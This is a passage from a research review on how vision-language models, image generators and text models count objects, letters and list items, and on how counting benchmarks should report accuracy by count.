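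The extra tokens are unlikely to have gone to making out small letters instead of searching, because GPT-5.5 used at least as many tokens on sharp pictures as on slightly blurred ones.

In the counting task, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed accurate as the number of Ts rose from one to four, and used more tokens. Neither model reliably undercounted. Wick had expected them to undercount if they searched as people do, because people who have found one target often miss others.

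Tokens are also a less direct measure than response time. People take longer to confirm that a target is absent than to find one, but the models used more tokens when the target was present. Opus 4.8 adjusts how much it reasons, and its token use correlated only weakly with human response times (0.21).

Jia and colleagues' token counts for larger sets support the same conclusion for some models. Gemini 3.7 Flash used a median of 480 tokens over all pictures and 1,720 for dot pictures with 40 or more dots. Flash-Lite used about 120 in both cases, so it wasn't doing more work on larger sets by itself, which may be why it gained so much from written reasoning and tags. More reasoning doesn't guarantee a longer range of exact counting, though. Grok 4.20 used more tokens than any other model, with a median of 4,288 on the large dot pictures, but was right on only 66% of the 50 shared ones.

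The closest equivalent of the human response-time curve would be a plot of reasoning tokens against the number of plain dots, from one to ten. A bend near four would suggest that the model switches from judging at a glance to counting. Wick's counts stop at four, and the medians from Jia and colleagues combine many different numbers, so neither can show one.

### Asking models to locate and label objects

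*Assessing the Visual Enumeration Abilities of Specialized Counting Architectures and Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mi and colleagues, 2025) compared three prompts on pictures of 8 to 40 objects. One prompt asked for just a number, another for a unique label for each object and a total, and the third for a labelled box around each object. The pictures were photographs from two collections and computer-generated scenes of coloured solids such as cubes.

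Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model throughout, with a best score of 80% on the generated scenes. Boxes improved its accuracy on these scenes but had a larger effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose best score was 61%. They made no reliable difference to GPT-5, whose best score was 21%. On one photograph collection, only Gemini improved, and only slightly. On the other, no prompt helped any model, partly because the human annotations were often doubtful.

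The prompt for the boxes didn't ask for a total, so the count was apparently the number of boxes. That makes the task easier, because the model doesn't have to turn its list into a number. The experiment also can't show whether small counts stay the same, since no picture had fewer than eight objects.

### Training models to point

The experiments so far used models as released. *Getting to the Point*, a later paper by Alghisi's group, compares prompting a model to point with training it to point. The researchers trained two versions of each of four open models on pictures of one to nine coloured shapes. One version learned to give the number directly, and the other learned to write the coordinates of every shape and then the number. The table gives the share of exact answers on pictures of 10 to 18 shapes, more than either version had seen in training. For the last column, the researchers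 counted the model's points themselves and ignored its stated total.

| Model | No extra training, direct | No extra training, asked to point | Trained, direct | Trained to point, stated total | Trained to point, number of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 21% | 3% | 31% | 19% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23% | 14% | 32% | 46% | 95% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 19% | 9% | 30% | 72% | 92% |
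| InternVL3.5-8B | 47% | 24% | 46% | 97% | 98% |

All four models did worse when asked to point, but training them to point let them find 10 to 18 shapes far more reliably. On the one to nine shapes covered by the training, both versions were right at least 93% of the time. The large benefit of pointing therefore began above nine, the highest number in the training pictures, not above four.

Molmo, a model that its developers had trained to point, shows the same contrast between prompting and training. It counted one to nine shapes correctly 53% of the time when answering directly and 99.95% of the time when asked to point first.

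Photographs were much harder. After training on scenes with up to 10 objects, the models' points gave the right number for only 16% to 34% of scenes with 11 to 20 objects. Versions trained to answer directly did worse, at 2% to 19%.

Haputhanthri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to point to objects by giving their coordinates, using pictures of 6 to 10 objects. The model still counted well at 11 to 15 objects, where the version trained to answer directly fell to 0% accuracy. A longer prompt did not fix the direct answers, and the original model did very poorly when asked to point. Replacing the coordinates with dots, or putting each object's description before its coordinates, also gave worse results.

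They then examined how Molmo tracks its position in the sequence of objects. While it writes an object's coordinates, its attention is mostly on that object. When the researchers replaced this attention with the pattern for an object later in the sequence, Molmo wrote the later object's position and carried on from there, skipping everything in between. When they shifted its attention back to an object it had already counted, it returned to where it had left off without recounting the objects in between, so a jump back causes few double counts. If other models track their position in the same way, this may be why precise pointers skip objects much more often than they count them twice.

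### Why pointing helps in some studies and not in others

Differences in training explain most of the conflict. Pointing helped models that had learned to do it, such as Molmo and the models trained for these experiments, and usually hurt models that were only told to point. The Gemini models fit this pattern, since Hou and colleagues attribute Gemini's success partly to training in object detection. GPT-5 mini's inaccurate pointing would also explain its drop in accuracy, and may be related to why boxes didn't help GPT-5.

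The Claude results fit this pattern less well. Labelled boxes clearly helped Sonnet 4.5, but tags on dots did not help the newer Sonnet 5, which pointed imprecisely. The difference may come from the pictures. A misplaced box labelled "red cube" still identifies one object if there is only one red cube, but a misplaced tag among identical black dots could belong to any of several dots.

The result also depends on how a study obtains the total. In *Getting to the Point*, Qwen2.5-VL-3B found the right number of shapes 80% of the time but stated the right total only 19% of the time. From the stated totals alone, training it to point would seem worse than training it to answer directly.

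### What the results imply for each explanation

The success of trained pointing is the best evidence so far that models struggle with large counts because they lack a counting procedure. A model trained to find up to nine shapes one by one can find eighteen, while a model trained to recognise totals up to nine mostly can't name larger totals. The poor results from prompting don't refute this, because a model that can't point accurately can't follow an instruction to count by pointing.

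The gap between points and stated totals supports part of the readout explanation. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had picked out the individual shapes and written down their positions, but still gave the wrong total. When the researchers gave the trained models the correct coordinates and a black picture, accuracy hardly changed, so the models were working out the total from the text. The problem was therefore not the link between vision and number words that Pang and colleagues describe. The models' training had included no lists of more than nine points.

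Haputhanthri's model may have avoided this problem because it numbered the coordinates as it wrote them. By the eleventh object, it had already written "11" and only had to repeat it. The models in *Getting to the Point* wrote pairs of coordinates with no running total, so their training taught them to point to objects one by one but not to keep count, which serial counting also requires.

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* also suggests that models fail to use count information captured by their image encoders. Probes recovered exact counts from the image encoder of Qwen3.5-27B for 61.7% of objects, while the model's answers were right for 3.0%. Extra visual cues did not make its exact answers reliable. Training only the language component raised accuracy on one task to 68.6%. However, the probes were trained on 800 labelled examples and the original model was not, so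 some of the gap reflects training on the task.

The interference explanation also has some support. After Haputhanthri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to point, the model attended much less to distracting objects that shared a colour or shape with the target. We would expect this if taking objects one at a time keeps their features from interfering. But they measured the effect in a search task, so it is weaker evidence of how interference affects counting.

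Four is not a special number in any of these results. With tags, the models' ranges on dots run from 3 to 100, and the benefit of trained pointing appears at counts above the largest one used in training, whatever that was. People start counting without being told to when a glance is not enough. But in the pointing and tagging experiments, the model is instructed or trained to list every object, so it uses the same procedure for three objects as for thirty.

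## Whether the pattern holds in image generation and text counting

A model isn't given a picture of objects when it draws four cups or counts the words in a list. If accuracy also drops sharply near four in these tasks, the way models process pictures can't be the only cause.

### Drawing a requested number of objects

Campbell and colleagues asked four image generators (Stable Diffusion Ultra, DALL-E 3 and Google's Parti and Muse) to draw one to ten of each of 100 foods and animals, and people counted the objects in the images. Average accuracy was very high for one to five objects and dropped sharply starting at six, much as it did when vision-language models counted objects in pictures. Campbell and colleagues attribute both limits to the binding problem.

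Testolin and colleagues found lower limits in 2025. They asked five image generators to draw one to ten apples, people, butterflies or dots, and counted the results with an automatic detector. Accuracy ranged from 28% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 44% for FLUX. They called a generator reliable at a number if it drew that many objects at least 67% of the time when asked to, and less than half the time when asked for a different number. Stable Diffusion 3.5 was reliable up to three objects, FLUX and DALL-E 2 up to two, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DALL-E 3 only for one.

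Both groups tested DALL-E 3, so the choice of generators does not explain the whole difference. The service itself may have changed. Testolin and colleagues measured 48% for DALL-E 3 in an earlier version of their work and 32% in the published one. They suspect that OpenAI had reduced the computing power used to run the model.

A single unbiased estimator with a Weber fraction of 0.2 would be right 45% of the time across counts of one to ten, and would be reliable for one and two objects but not three. FLUX's results match on both points, but its average error was 25% of the requested number, while the estimator's would be about 14%. Some mistakes were plainly not estimation errors. When asked for eight dots, FLUX and DALL-E 2 sometimes arranged the wrong number of dots in a figure 8.

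Strictly speaking, an image generator can't subitize, because it starts with the number word and produces the set. The closest human equivalent is asking a child to hand over three toys. A drop in accuracy near four would show that the generator follows small number words more accurately than large ones, but not that it recognizes the size of small sets at a glance.

### Requests for more than ten objects

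Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, tested five open image generators and had people count the objects in the pictures. The most accurate, Qwen-Image, showed no sign of a break at four objects. It drew the right number in 100% of pictures for two objects, 94% for both four and six, and 50% for eight. For 12, 16, 20, 25 and 30 objects, the figures were 63%, 25%, 13%, 6% and 0%. Each figure comes from only 16 pictures, so the rise from eight to 12 objects is a difference of two pictures.

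Large requests need a measure other than exact accuracy, because a generator that loosely follows a large number will almost never match it exactly, and neither will one that ignores it. These generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. Yue and Vance kept the noise the same and changed only the number in the prompt. They checked how often the larger request produced more objects, leaving out ties. A generator that ignores the number would score about 50%.

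| Generator | Larger request gives more, 2–8 | Larger request gives more, 12–25 | Exact, 12–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 80% | 57% | 4% |
| SDXL | 89% | 65% | 3% |
| FLUX.2 klein | 89% | 73% | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 99% | 78% | 21% |

For comparison, an estimator whose results scatter by 30% to 45% would score 72% to 80% on requests for 12 to 25. The number of objects that FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image draw therefore still depends on the number requested in that range, though loosely.

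Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium stops following the requested number of objects soon after ten. It typically drew between four and nine objects whether the request was for twelve or thirty. For these large requests, changing the number altered the count about as much as changing the starting noise did, and in no consistent direction. For small requests, changing the number moved the count towards the new request. Errors on small and large numbers therefore differ in kind, but the change comes well above four and at different points in different generators.

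Yue and Vance also looked for the cause in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The model's encoding of the prompt kept large numbers in roughly the right order. A version they trained on wrongly labelled crowds drew more than thirty objects for every requested number from 12 to 25, so the model can draw crowds. When they started the unmodified model from a noisy grid containing the requested number of objects, it kept the right number 59% of the time, compared with 4% from the prompt alone. The model seems to lack a link from large number words to layouts. Pang's small model similarly lacked a link from large sets of stones to number words.

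Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, propose that objects collide. Suppose a picture has room for *M* separate objects and the generator places each of *n* objects in one of those *M* regions at random. Two objects in the same region merge into one. The chance that all of them stay separate is

P(exact) = (1 − 1/*M*)(1 − 2/*M*) … (1 − (*n* − 1)/*M*)

With 50 regions, the chance that every object lands in a different region is 88% for four objects, 73% for six and 38% for ten. The interference formula given earlier produces almost the same figures with *c* at 2%, because each pair of objects has a one in 50 chance of landing in the same region. So merging on the canvas and interference between internal representations predict nearly the same accuracy curve.

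The collision theory predicts that neat layouts help, and the nine systems tested scored higher when the prompt asked for a grid than for a natural scene or a random arrangement. But collisions can only reduce the number of objects, so they can't explain why several generators tended to draw too many, as Testolin and colleagues found. They also can't explain why FLUX.1-dev drew only one or two objects when asked for thirty.

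The *NumBench* scores come from automatic detectors, which can be unreliable even for small sets. In *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared automatic and human counts of generated pictures with target counts of two to six. On pictures of three- or four-leaflet clovers that people judged countable, GPT-5.5 matched the human count only 60% of the time. All four automatic methods tested ranked two of the image generators in the opposite order from people.

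### Letters hidden inside tokens

In text, a token is often a whole word or part of a word. If "strawberry" is split into "straw" and "berry", the model receives two tokens and no separate letters. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that this makes counting the *r*s harder but not impossible. A model could learn how many *r*s each token in its vocabulary contains and add them up, which for "strawberry" gives 1 + 2 = 3.

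Measurements also suggest that tokenization is only part of the problem. In *CharBench* (2025), accuracy at counting letters depended strongly on how often the letter occurred, and less on how the word was split into tokens. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" to most letter-counting questions, while Llama models gave every answer about equally often. A model that always answers "1" is right only when the letter occurs once, so its accuracy would drop sharply after one even though it never counts.

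Models do much better when they can reason first. *SyntaxBench* (2026) switched on hidden reasoning where models had it, and one model gave the exact letter count in at least 90% of its 400 answers.

### Adding at once or keeping a tally

A model that answers immediately must do all its counting inside its layers. If it counted step by step, each layer could do at most one step, so a model with *N* layers could not count to *N* + 1, as *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) argues. Writing a tally removes this limit. After writing "apple 1, banana 2", the model only has to add one to the last number it wrote. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) shows that such a tally lets a model count perfectly under ideal conditions.

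A model can also add up all the items at once instead of step by step. The difficulty is keeping different kinds of items separate. Suppose a model represents each token as a list of *d* numbers. If there are at most *d* kinds of token, each can have its own direction, and the model can total one kind without interference from the rest. With more kinds, the directions overlap, so every "b" adds a little to the total for "a". *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024), by Yehudai and colleagues, proves that a model can then count exactly only with weights so large that it is very unlikely to learn them. In their experiments, models of up to four billion parameters also failed to count beyond the range they had trained on.

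Later theory places fewer limits on what transformers can represent. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that they can express any condition on counts built from polynomial inequalities, such as whether the square of the number of *a*s exceeds the number of *b*s, though training may not find the necessary weights. The theoretical limits depend on the number of layers, the width of the representations and the vocabulary, and none of them gives a reason to expect a break at four.

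### Counting a list without writing anything down

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models lists of 3 to 15 items and asked for only the number of items. The table shows the share of exact answers from five of the models on lists of common English words, with twenty lists at each length.

| Items | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemma 2 27B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
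|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 55% | 100% |
| 5 | 90% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| 7 | 80% | 95% | 25% | 30% | 75% |
| 8 | 85% | 95% | 15% | 0% | 75% |
| 9 | 65% | 85% | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 100% | 80% | 75% | 0% | 15% |
| 11 | 5% | 95% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 75% | 60% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 13 | 25% | 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
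| 14 | 85% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 | 0% | 65% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All five models count three words perfectly and most do worse on long lists, but none shows a marked drop just after four. Gemma's accuracy drops sharply after five words, OLMo's after six and Llama's after eight. Qwen2.5-32B always counts ten words correctly but almost always miscounts eleven, usually answering "12". An estimator whose noise grows smoothly with the count would not produce this pattern.

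Splitting the items into more tokens did not make them harder to count. All seven models counted random strings of letters and digits more accurately than common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though the strings took about four times as many tokens. The strings are more distinctive, so less interference between similar items may explain the difference.

When the models were wrong, a probe of the last layer still recovered the true number in 85% to 96% of cases. But a probe trained on lists of up to ten items gave about ten for every longer list, so the models don't seem to store the count on an open-ended scale. When the researchers told three of the models to list the items before answering, accuracy on lists of 10 to 15 items rose to at least 97%.

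Two other papers also place the error late in the process. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes it as a failure to route the count to the output. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) finds that models store the count in directions that line up poorly with those the output layer uses for digits. The paper's repair changes only nine rows of the output layer, which has one row of weights for every token it can produce.

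*Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) provides a smoother curve. It reports the average accuracy of eleven models at counting Chinese characters without written reasoning. The last column shows what the interference formula predicts if each pair has a 5% chance of confusion.

| Characters | Eleven models | Interference, *c* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 100% |
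| 2 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 85% | 86% |
| 4 | 72% | 74% |
| 5 | 60% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 46% |
| 7 | 32% | 34% |
| 8 | 20% | 24% |
| 9 | 12% | 16% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |

The formula is never off by more than four points, while an unbiased estimator that matched the result for four characters would still be right a third of the time for ten. Accuracy declines from the second character onward, with no abrupt change at four. The match doesn't prove that characters interfere in pairs, since the collision theory gives nearly the same curve and the eleven models averaged here could have very different individual curves. The prompt also asked how many "tokens" the sentence contained, so some models may have counted a different unit.

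### Long rows of identical letters

In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count repeated items, such as a row of *a*s separated by commas. They defined a model's capacity as the length up to which it counts correctly more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

Accuracy stayed close to 100% and then collapsed, typically falling from above 80% to below 20% over a range one tenth of the model's capacity (about five items for a capacity of 50). An estimator that obeys Weber's law would show the same fall only if the number of items grew fivefold. The wrong answers also don't look like noisy estimates. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors, and its last digit was nearly always right, so it apparently counted the units correctly but dropped a hundred.

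Where the break occurs depends on the format. Claude Sonnet 5 counted *a*s up to 89 when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did. Llama 4 Maverick's capacity was 55 for "a" and 5 for "aa", so a tester who tried only "aa" might conclude that the model had a human-like limit.

Switching on reasoning left the median capacity unchanged across 77 models, although it used 224 times as many tokens in the median case. Dai and Fan explain that a tally helps only if the model can tie each number it writes to a particular item. It can write "banana 2" when counting a list of different words, but nothing marks where it stopped in a row of identical *a*s. Coordinates solve this problem for identical dots in a picture, which may partly explain why trained pointing works so well.

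Some models keep a running count as they read. Dai and Fan took the internal states for the last eight to twelve items of one sequence and inserted them into another, then let the model continue with new items. In gpt-oss-20b, the answer continued exactly from the inserted count in 10 of 13 cases. The same change worked in 9 of 20 cases in Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 in gpt-oss-120b.

### What text counting implies for the explanations

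Models also count small numbers more accurately in text, but they have no general limit near four. The point at which accuracy fails ranges from a few characters to hundreds of letters. Since counting text involves no image encoder, the advantage for small numbers doesn't require visual individuation. Errors that only pictures can cause, such as mistaking two overlapping shapes for one, still need a visual explanation.

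The text results mostly favour interference, which isn't specific to vision, over a fixed number of visual slots as the explanation for counting errors. Distinctive strings are easier to count than common words, just as the models that Campbell and colleagues tested counted varied shapes more easily than identical ones. But interference that builds gradually doesn't explain why a model counts ten words perfectly and fails at eleven.

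Training frequency could explain the general advantage of small numbers in all three tasks. Testolin and colleagues found that larger numbers are rarer in two large collections of captioned pictures, following a power law, though round tens are more common than the trend predicts. Frequency explains individual failures less well. Ait Hou and colleagues found that numbers that were more frequent in a sample of OLMo's training data were generally easier (a correlation of 0.66), but this relationship disappeared for eight and above (−0.12).

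The readout explanation has the strongest support in text counting, because a model often still represents the true count internally when it gives the wrong answer. But readout errors don't all have the same cause. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2 27B both tend to replace odd numbers with nearby even ones. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of one late component, which corrected about 20% of these errors in Qwen but only 5.5% in Gemma. Across Qwen's full set of lists, the same change corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong.

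## How counting tests should report small and large counts

A benchmark's overall score depends on how often each count appears in it. On NumerosityVLM, the four stronger models' accuracy fell from 94.94% in the lowest band of counts to 85.56% in the middle band and 52.15% in the highest. Fu and colleagues used the same number of pictures in each band, so the overall score of 77.55% is the simple average of the three. The same models would have scored 95% on a test with only the lowest band and 52% on one with only the highest.

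Few benchmarks weight the bands equally. If 80% of the pictures came from the lowest band, 15% from the middle and 5% from the highest, these models would score 91% overall. Raising their accuracy in the highest band from 52% to 100% would add only 2.4 points.

Such lopsided mixtures are common. *CountVideoBench* (Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine video benchmarks that include counting questions. The median count was five or lower in all nine, and the three most common counts made up between 45% and 93% of the videos. One benchmark has counts up to 1,203, but its median is one. In another, a third of the correct answers are "three", so a model could score 33% by always answering "three".

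### What the common benchmarks measure

The table shows how one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored on six tests. The CountBench score comes from Che and colleagues, who used a question-and-answer version of the test. The PixMo-Count and FSC-147 scores come from Jia and colleagues, who used samples of 90 and 100 photographs.

| Test | Size | Counts tested | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CountBench (photographs) | 488 | up to 10 | 88% |
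| NumerosityVLM (drawn objects) | 10,800 | 12 values from 1 to 100 | 84% |
| PixMo-Count (photographs) | 540 | 2–10 | 62% |
| HoloCount (mixed pictures) | 2,480 | 0–149 | 58% |
| CountVideoBench (synthetic videos) | 2,600 | 26 values from 5 to 50 | 19% |
| FSC-147 (photographs) | 6,135 | 8–80 in the sample | 11% |

A high score on CountBench or PixMo-Count shows that a model usually gives the exact number for up to ten objects in ordinary photographs, but not that it counts them. A model that only estimated, without bias and with a Weber fraction of 0.05, would score 88% on pictures spread evenly over 2 to 10 objects. On FSC-147's 8 to 80 objects, it would score about 30%.

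A high score on FSC-147 would therefore be much better evidence of counting, but a low score is hard to interpret because the photographs are cluttered as well as crowded. The dataset also has no sets of fewer than eight objects, so it can't show whether the model handles small sets differently.

The range of counts does not explain all the differences between tests. CountBench and PixMo-Count both stop at ten, yet Qwen3-VL-8B scored 26 points higher on CountBench. The photographs probably differ in difficulty, and the two groups may have worded the question differently. In the tests by Hou and colleagues, all with at most 40 objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro's best score was 80% on computer-generated solids, 51% on FSC-147, and 4% on FSCD-LVIS, a collection of photographs in which many objects are cut off at the edges.

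A newer test, *HoloCount* by Deng, Qiao and Wan (2026), divides its questions into twenty subsets, including objects of a given colour, partly hidden objects and objects that are not in the picture. Its counts run up to 149, but the median is three and 65% of the answers are between one and five. The overall score weights every question equally, so the 100 pictures of densely packed symbols make up 4% of it and the 250 questions about absent objects make up 10%.

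Two models with nearly the same overall score can therefore have very different abilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.7% overall and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 75.0%. On the dense pictures, Gemini was right 49% of the time and Qwen 5%. On absent objects, where the right answer is zero, Gemini was right 55% of the time and Qwen 90%. These subsets group questions by type rather than by count, so their scores can't show at what count either model's accuracy starts to fall.

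### The November 2026 standings

The computer-vision company Roboflow runs a public leaderboard for counting, the *Object Counting Benchmark*. These are some of its leading entries as of 19 November 2026, with one lower-ranked entry for comparison. "Effort" is how much the model may reason before it answers, and each score is the average of three runs.

| Model | Effort | Score | Range of runs | Right answers out of 222 |
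|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | high | 92.8% | 91.9–94.6% | 206 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | low | 92.3% | 91.9–93.2% | 205 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | low | 90.1% | 89.2–91.9% | 200 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | high | 90.1% | 87.8–91.9% | 200 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | low | 88.3% | 87.8–89.2% | 196 |
| Qwen4 Max | high | 80.6% | 79.7–81.1% | 179 |

The last column is calculated. The leaderboard does not give the number of images, but all the single-run scores are multiples of 1/74, which suggests 74 images and 222 answers over three runs. If so, the top two entries in the table differ by one answer.

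The range across runs also understates the uncertainty. It shows how much a model's score varies when the test is repeated on the same images, but not how much it would vary on other images. With 74 images, a score of 92.8% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 85% to 97%.

A second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, judges whether each answer matches the true count, and accepts a correct number even when an explanation comes with it. A stricter score, reported beside the main one, requires the answer to contain exactly one whole number. One low-effort entry scores 79.3% with the judge but 35.1% under the strict rule, presumably because the model wrote out its working.

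The five sample questions, which include counting workers on a building site and capsules in a blister pack, have true counts of 4, 6, 8, 22 and 22. The benchmark goes beyond small sets, but its single score doesn't show how models do on small and large sets separately. Suppose 12 of the 74 images held more than twenty objects. A model that made five mistakes, all on those images, would score 93% overall but 58% on the large sets.

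### Why neighbouring counts matter

Chapus and colleagues designed their benchmark to give every count equal weight. It has 100 short videos for each of 26 counts, which form groups of consecutive numbers such as 18 to 22. Each video shows identical-looking cubes or spheres on a white floor while the camera turns, and the sixteen models received ten frames per video.

Most of LLaVA-Video-7B's answers were 20, 30 or 50. It was right on 95% of videos with 20 objects and none of those with 21. It was right on 94% of videos with 50 objects and none of those with 40, because it never answered "40". Its overall score was 26.8%, but a test with only 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 objects would have given it 56%.

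GPT-5.4 scored 25.7% overall, almost the same as LLaVA-Video-7B. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 95% at five objects to 7% at 20, but 70.5% of its answers were within about a tenth of the true count. It was mostly estimating well, while LLaVA-Video-7B kept giving the same few numbers.

Twenty volunteers who saw the same frames from 104 of the videos were right 91% of the time. Their accuracy fell gradually from about 99% on the smallest sets to 74% at 50, with no sudden peaks. They had unlimited time, so their results show that the objects can be counted but don't compare people and models under the same conditions. The models' low scores also don't measure counting alone, because at least one object left the frame in 83% of the videos and the models had to combine several views.

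### How many pictures each count needs

A test can have thousands of pictures and still too few at each count. If a model is right on 80% of *m* pictures, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / *m*)

With twelve pictures per count, as in the main dot test by Jia and colleagues, the margin of error is about 23 percentage points. To find a break, a tester has to compare accuracy at two counts, and the margin for the difference is about 1.4 times as wide if the pictures are independent.

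| Pictures per count | Margin for one count | Margin for the difference between two counts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 23 points | 32 points |
| 50 | 11 points | 16 points |
| 100 | 8 points | 11 points |
| 200 | 6 points | 8 points |
| 400 | 4 points | 6 points |

With twelve pictures at each count, a model's true accuracy could fall by 20 points between four objects and five without producing a statistically clear difference. Even a model that gets all twelve right could have a true accuracy as low as 74%, while 200 out of 200 would rule out anything below about 98%.

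Small samples make limits such as R80 uncertain too. GPT-5 mini's interval on dots runs from 3 to 12, which is too wide to show whether its accuracy drops just after four.

### A test that could decide the question

A better test would show every whole number from 1 to 10, and then 12, 15 and groups of neighbours such as 19 to 21, 29 to 31, 49 to 51 and 74 to 76. The neighbours would expose a model that prefers round numbers. That makes 24 counts, with 200 pictures of each in every condition. The rest of the design would be as follows:

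1. Choose 76 positions for each layout in advance and fill only the first *n*. Pictures with four, five and six objects then differ by one object at a time, which keeps an unusually easy or hard layout from looking like an effect of number. Some pictures should also keep the objects' total area fixed.
2. Ask for a number without offering options. Use at least two wordings, since rewording the question lowered LLaVA-Video-7B's score from 27% to 19% in one case.
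3. Make the objects overlap in half the pictures, with the same share of each object covered whether there are three or thirty.
4. Add distractors to half the pictures, and vary their number independently of the number of targets.
5. Use familiar objects in half the pictures and invented shapes in the other half. A smaller set should cover altered familiar things, such as the five-legged animals used by Vo and colleagues.
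6. Run every picture with reasoning off and on, and record the number of reasoning tokens.

Existing tests use some of these controls, but often only on larger sets. Jia and colleagues' pictures with distractors have at least six targets, and their pictures of touching dots have at least 15 dots. The pictures with distractors also have as many distractors as targets, so a model could find the answer by halving the total number of objects.

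Scores for models with reasoning turned on should also be broken down by count. Deng and colleagues found that reasoning raised the overall scores of six Qwen3.5 models by 11 to 15 points, but those scores don't show whether the gain came from small or large counts. Many of their questions also require arithmetic, such as asking how many more apples than oranges there are. Labels for reasoning settings can also mislead, because "low effort" switches reasoning off in Qwen models but only selects a lower setting in Claude and GPT models, according to Roboflow's *Vision Evals*.

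For each count, the tester should publish the share of exact answers, the average signed error, the spread of the answers and the share of pictures that got no numerical answer. Deng and colleagues say that models systematically undercount dense scenes, but they give only unsigned errors for those scenes, which can't distinguish undercounting from overcounting. Missing answers matter because tests usually score them as wrong. LLaVA-Video-72B gave a number for only 2% of the videos with 50 objects, so we can learn little from its zero score there about the size of its counting errors.

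Reporting the full distribution of errors is also useful. On HoloCount's dense pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro was within 5% of the true number 79% of the time, yet it missed by an average of 10.5 objects across all its answers, so the remaining fifth must have missed by about 39 objects or more on average. A single noisy estimator would not produce so many near-exact answers alongside such large errors.

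The tester would then look for a condition that widens the spread of answers for two to four objects but not for six to ten, as distraction did for the people tested by Burr and colleagues. This works only if models sometimes miscount three or four objects, so the objects must be hard to see.

With two settings each for overlap, distractors and familiarity, the main test would need 38,400 pictures. Roboflow lists a cost of 2.1 cents per image for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, so one pass would cost about $800. Crowded pictures could cost more if they make the model reason for longer. Jia and colleagues spent $153 on about 67,000 calls to their nine models, so a pass with cheaper models would cost far less.

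### Separate scores without a fixed line at four

Separate scores for small and large sets would help someone who needs a model to check packs of 22 capsules and has little use for a score that mostly reflects sets of three. They would also show when a model improves on one range but gets worse on the other. Four is a convenient dividing line because it allows comparison with research on people, and because the tester can't move it afterwards to make a result look better.

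Averaging accuracy over two bands can make a smooth decline look like a break. An unbiased estimator with a Weber fraction of 0.10 would average 92% accuracy on one to four objects and 57% on five to eight. That 35-point gap could be mistaken for the end of a subitizing range, even though the estimator works the same way for four objects as for five and its accuracy falls by only 11 points between them.

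A line at four also groups very different models together. On plain dots, a model that starts to fail at eight falls in the same category as one that is still accurate at 100, because both perform well on counts below the line and differ only above it.

Testers could avoid both problems by publishing accuracy at every count and adding summary scores for bands such as 1 to 4, 5 to 10, 11 to 30 and above 30, weighting each count equally within a band. A limit such as R80, with its interval, would show the count up to which each model stays accurate. It shouldn't replace the full curve, because for LLaVA-Video-7B the fit behind R80 would smooth away the peaks at 20 and 50, which are the clearest sign that the model isn't counting.
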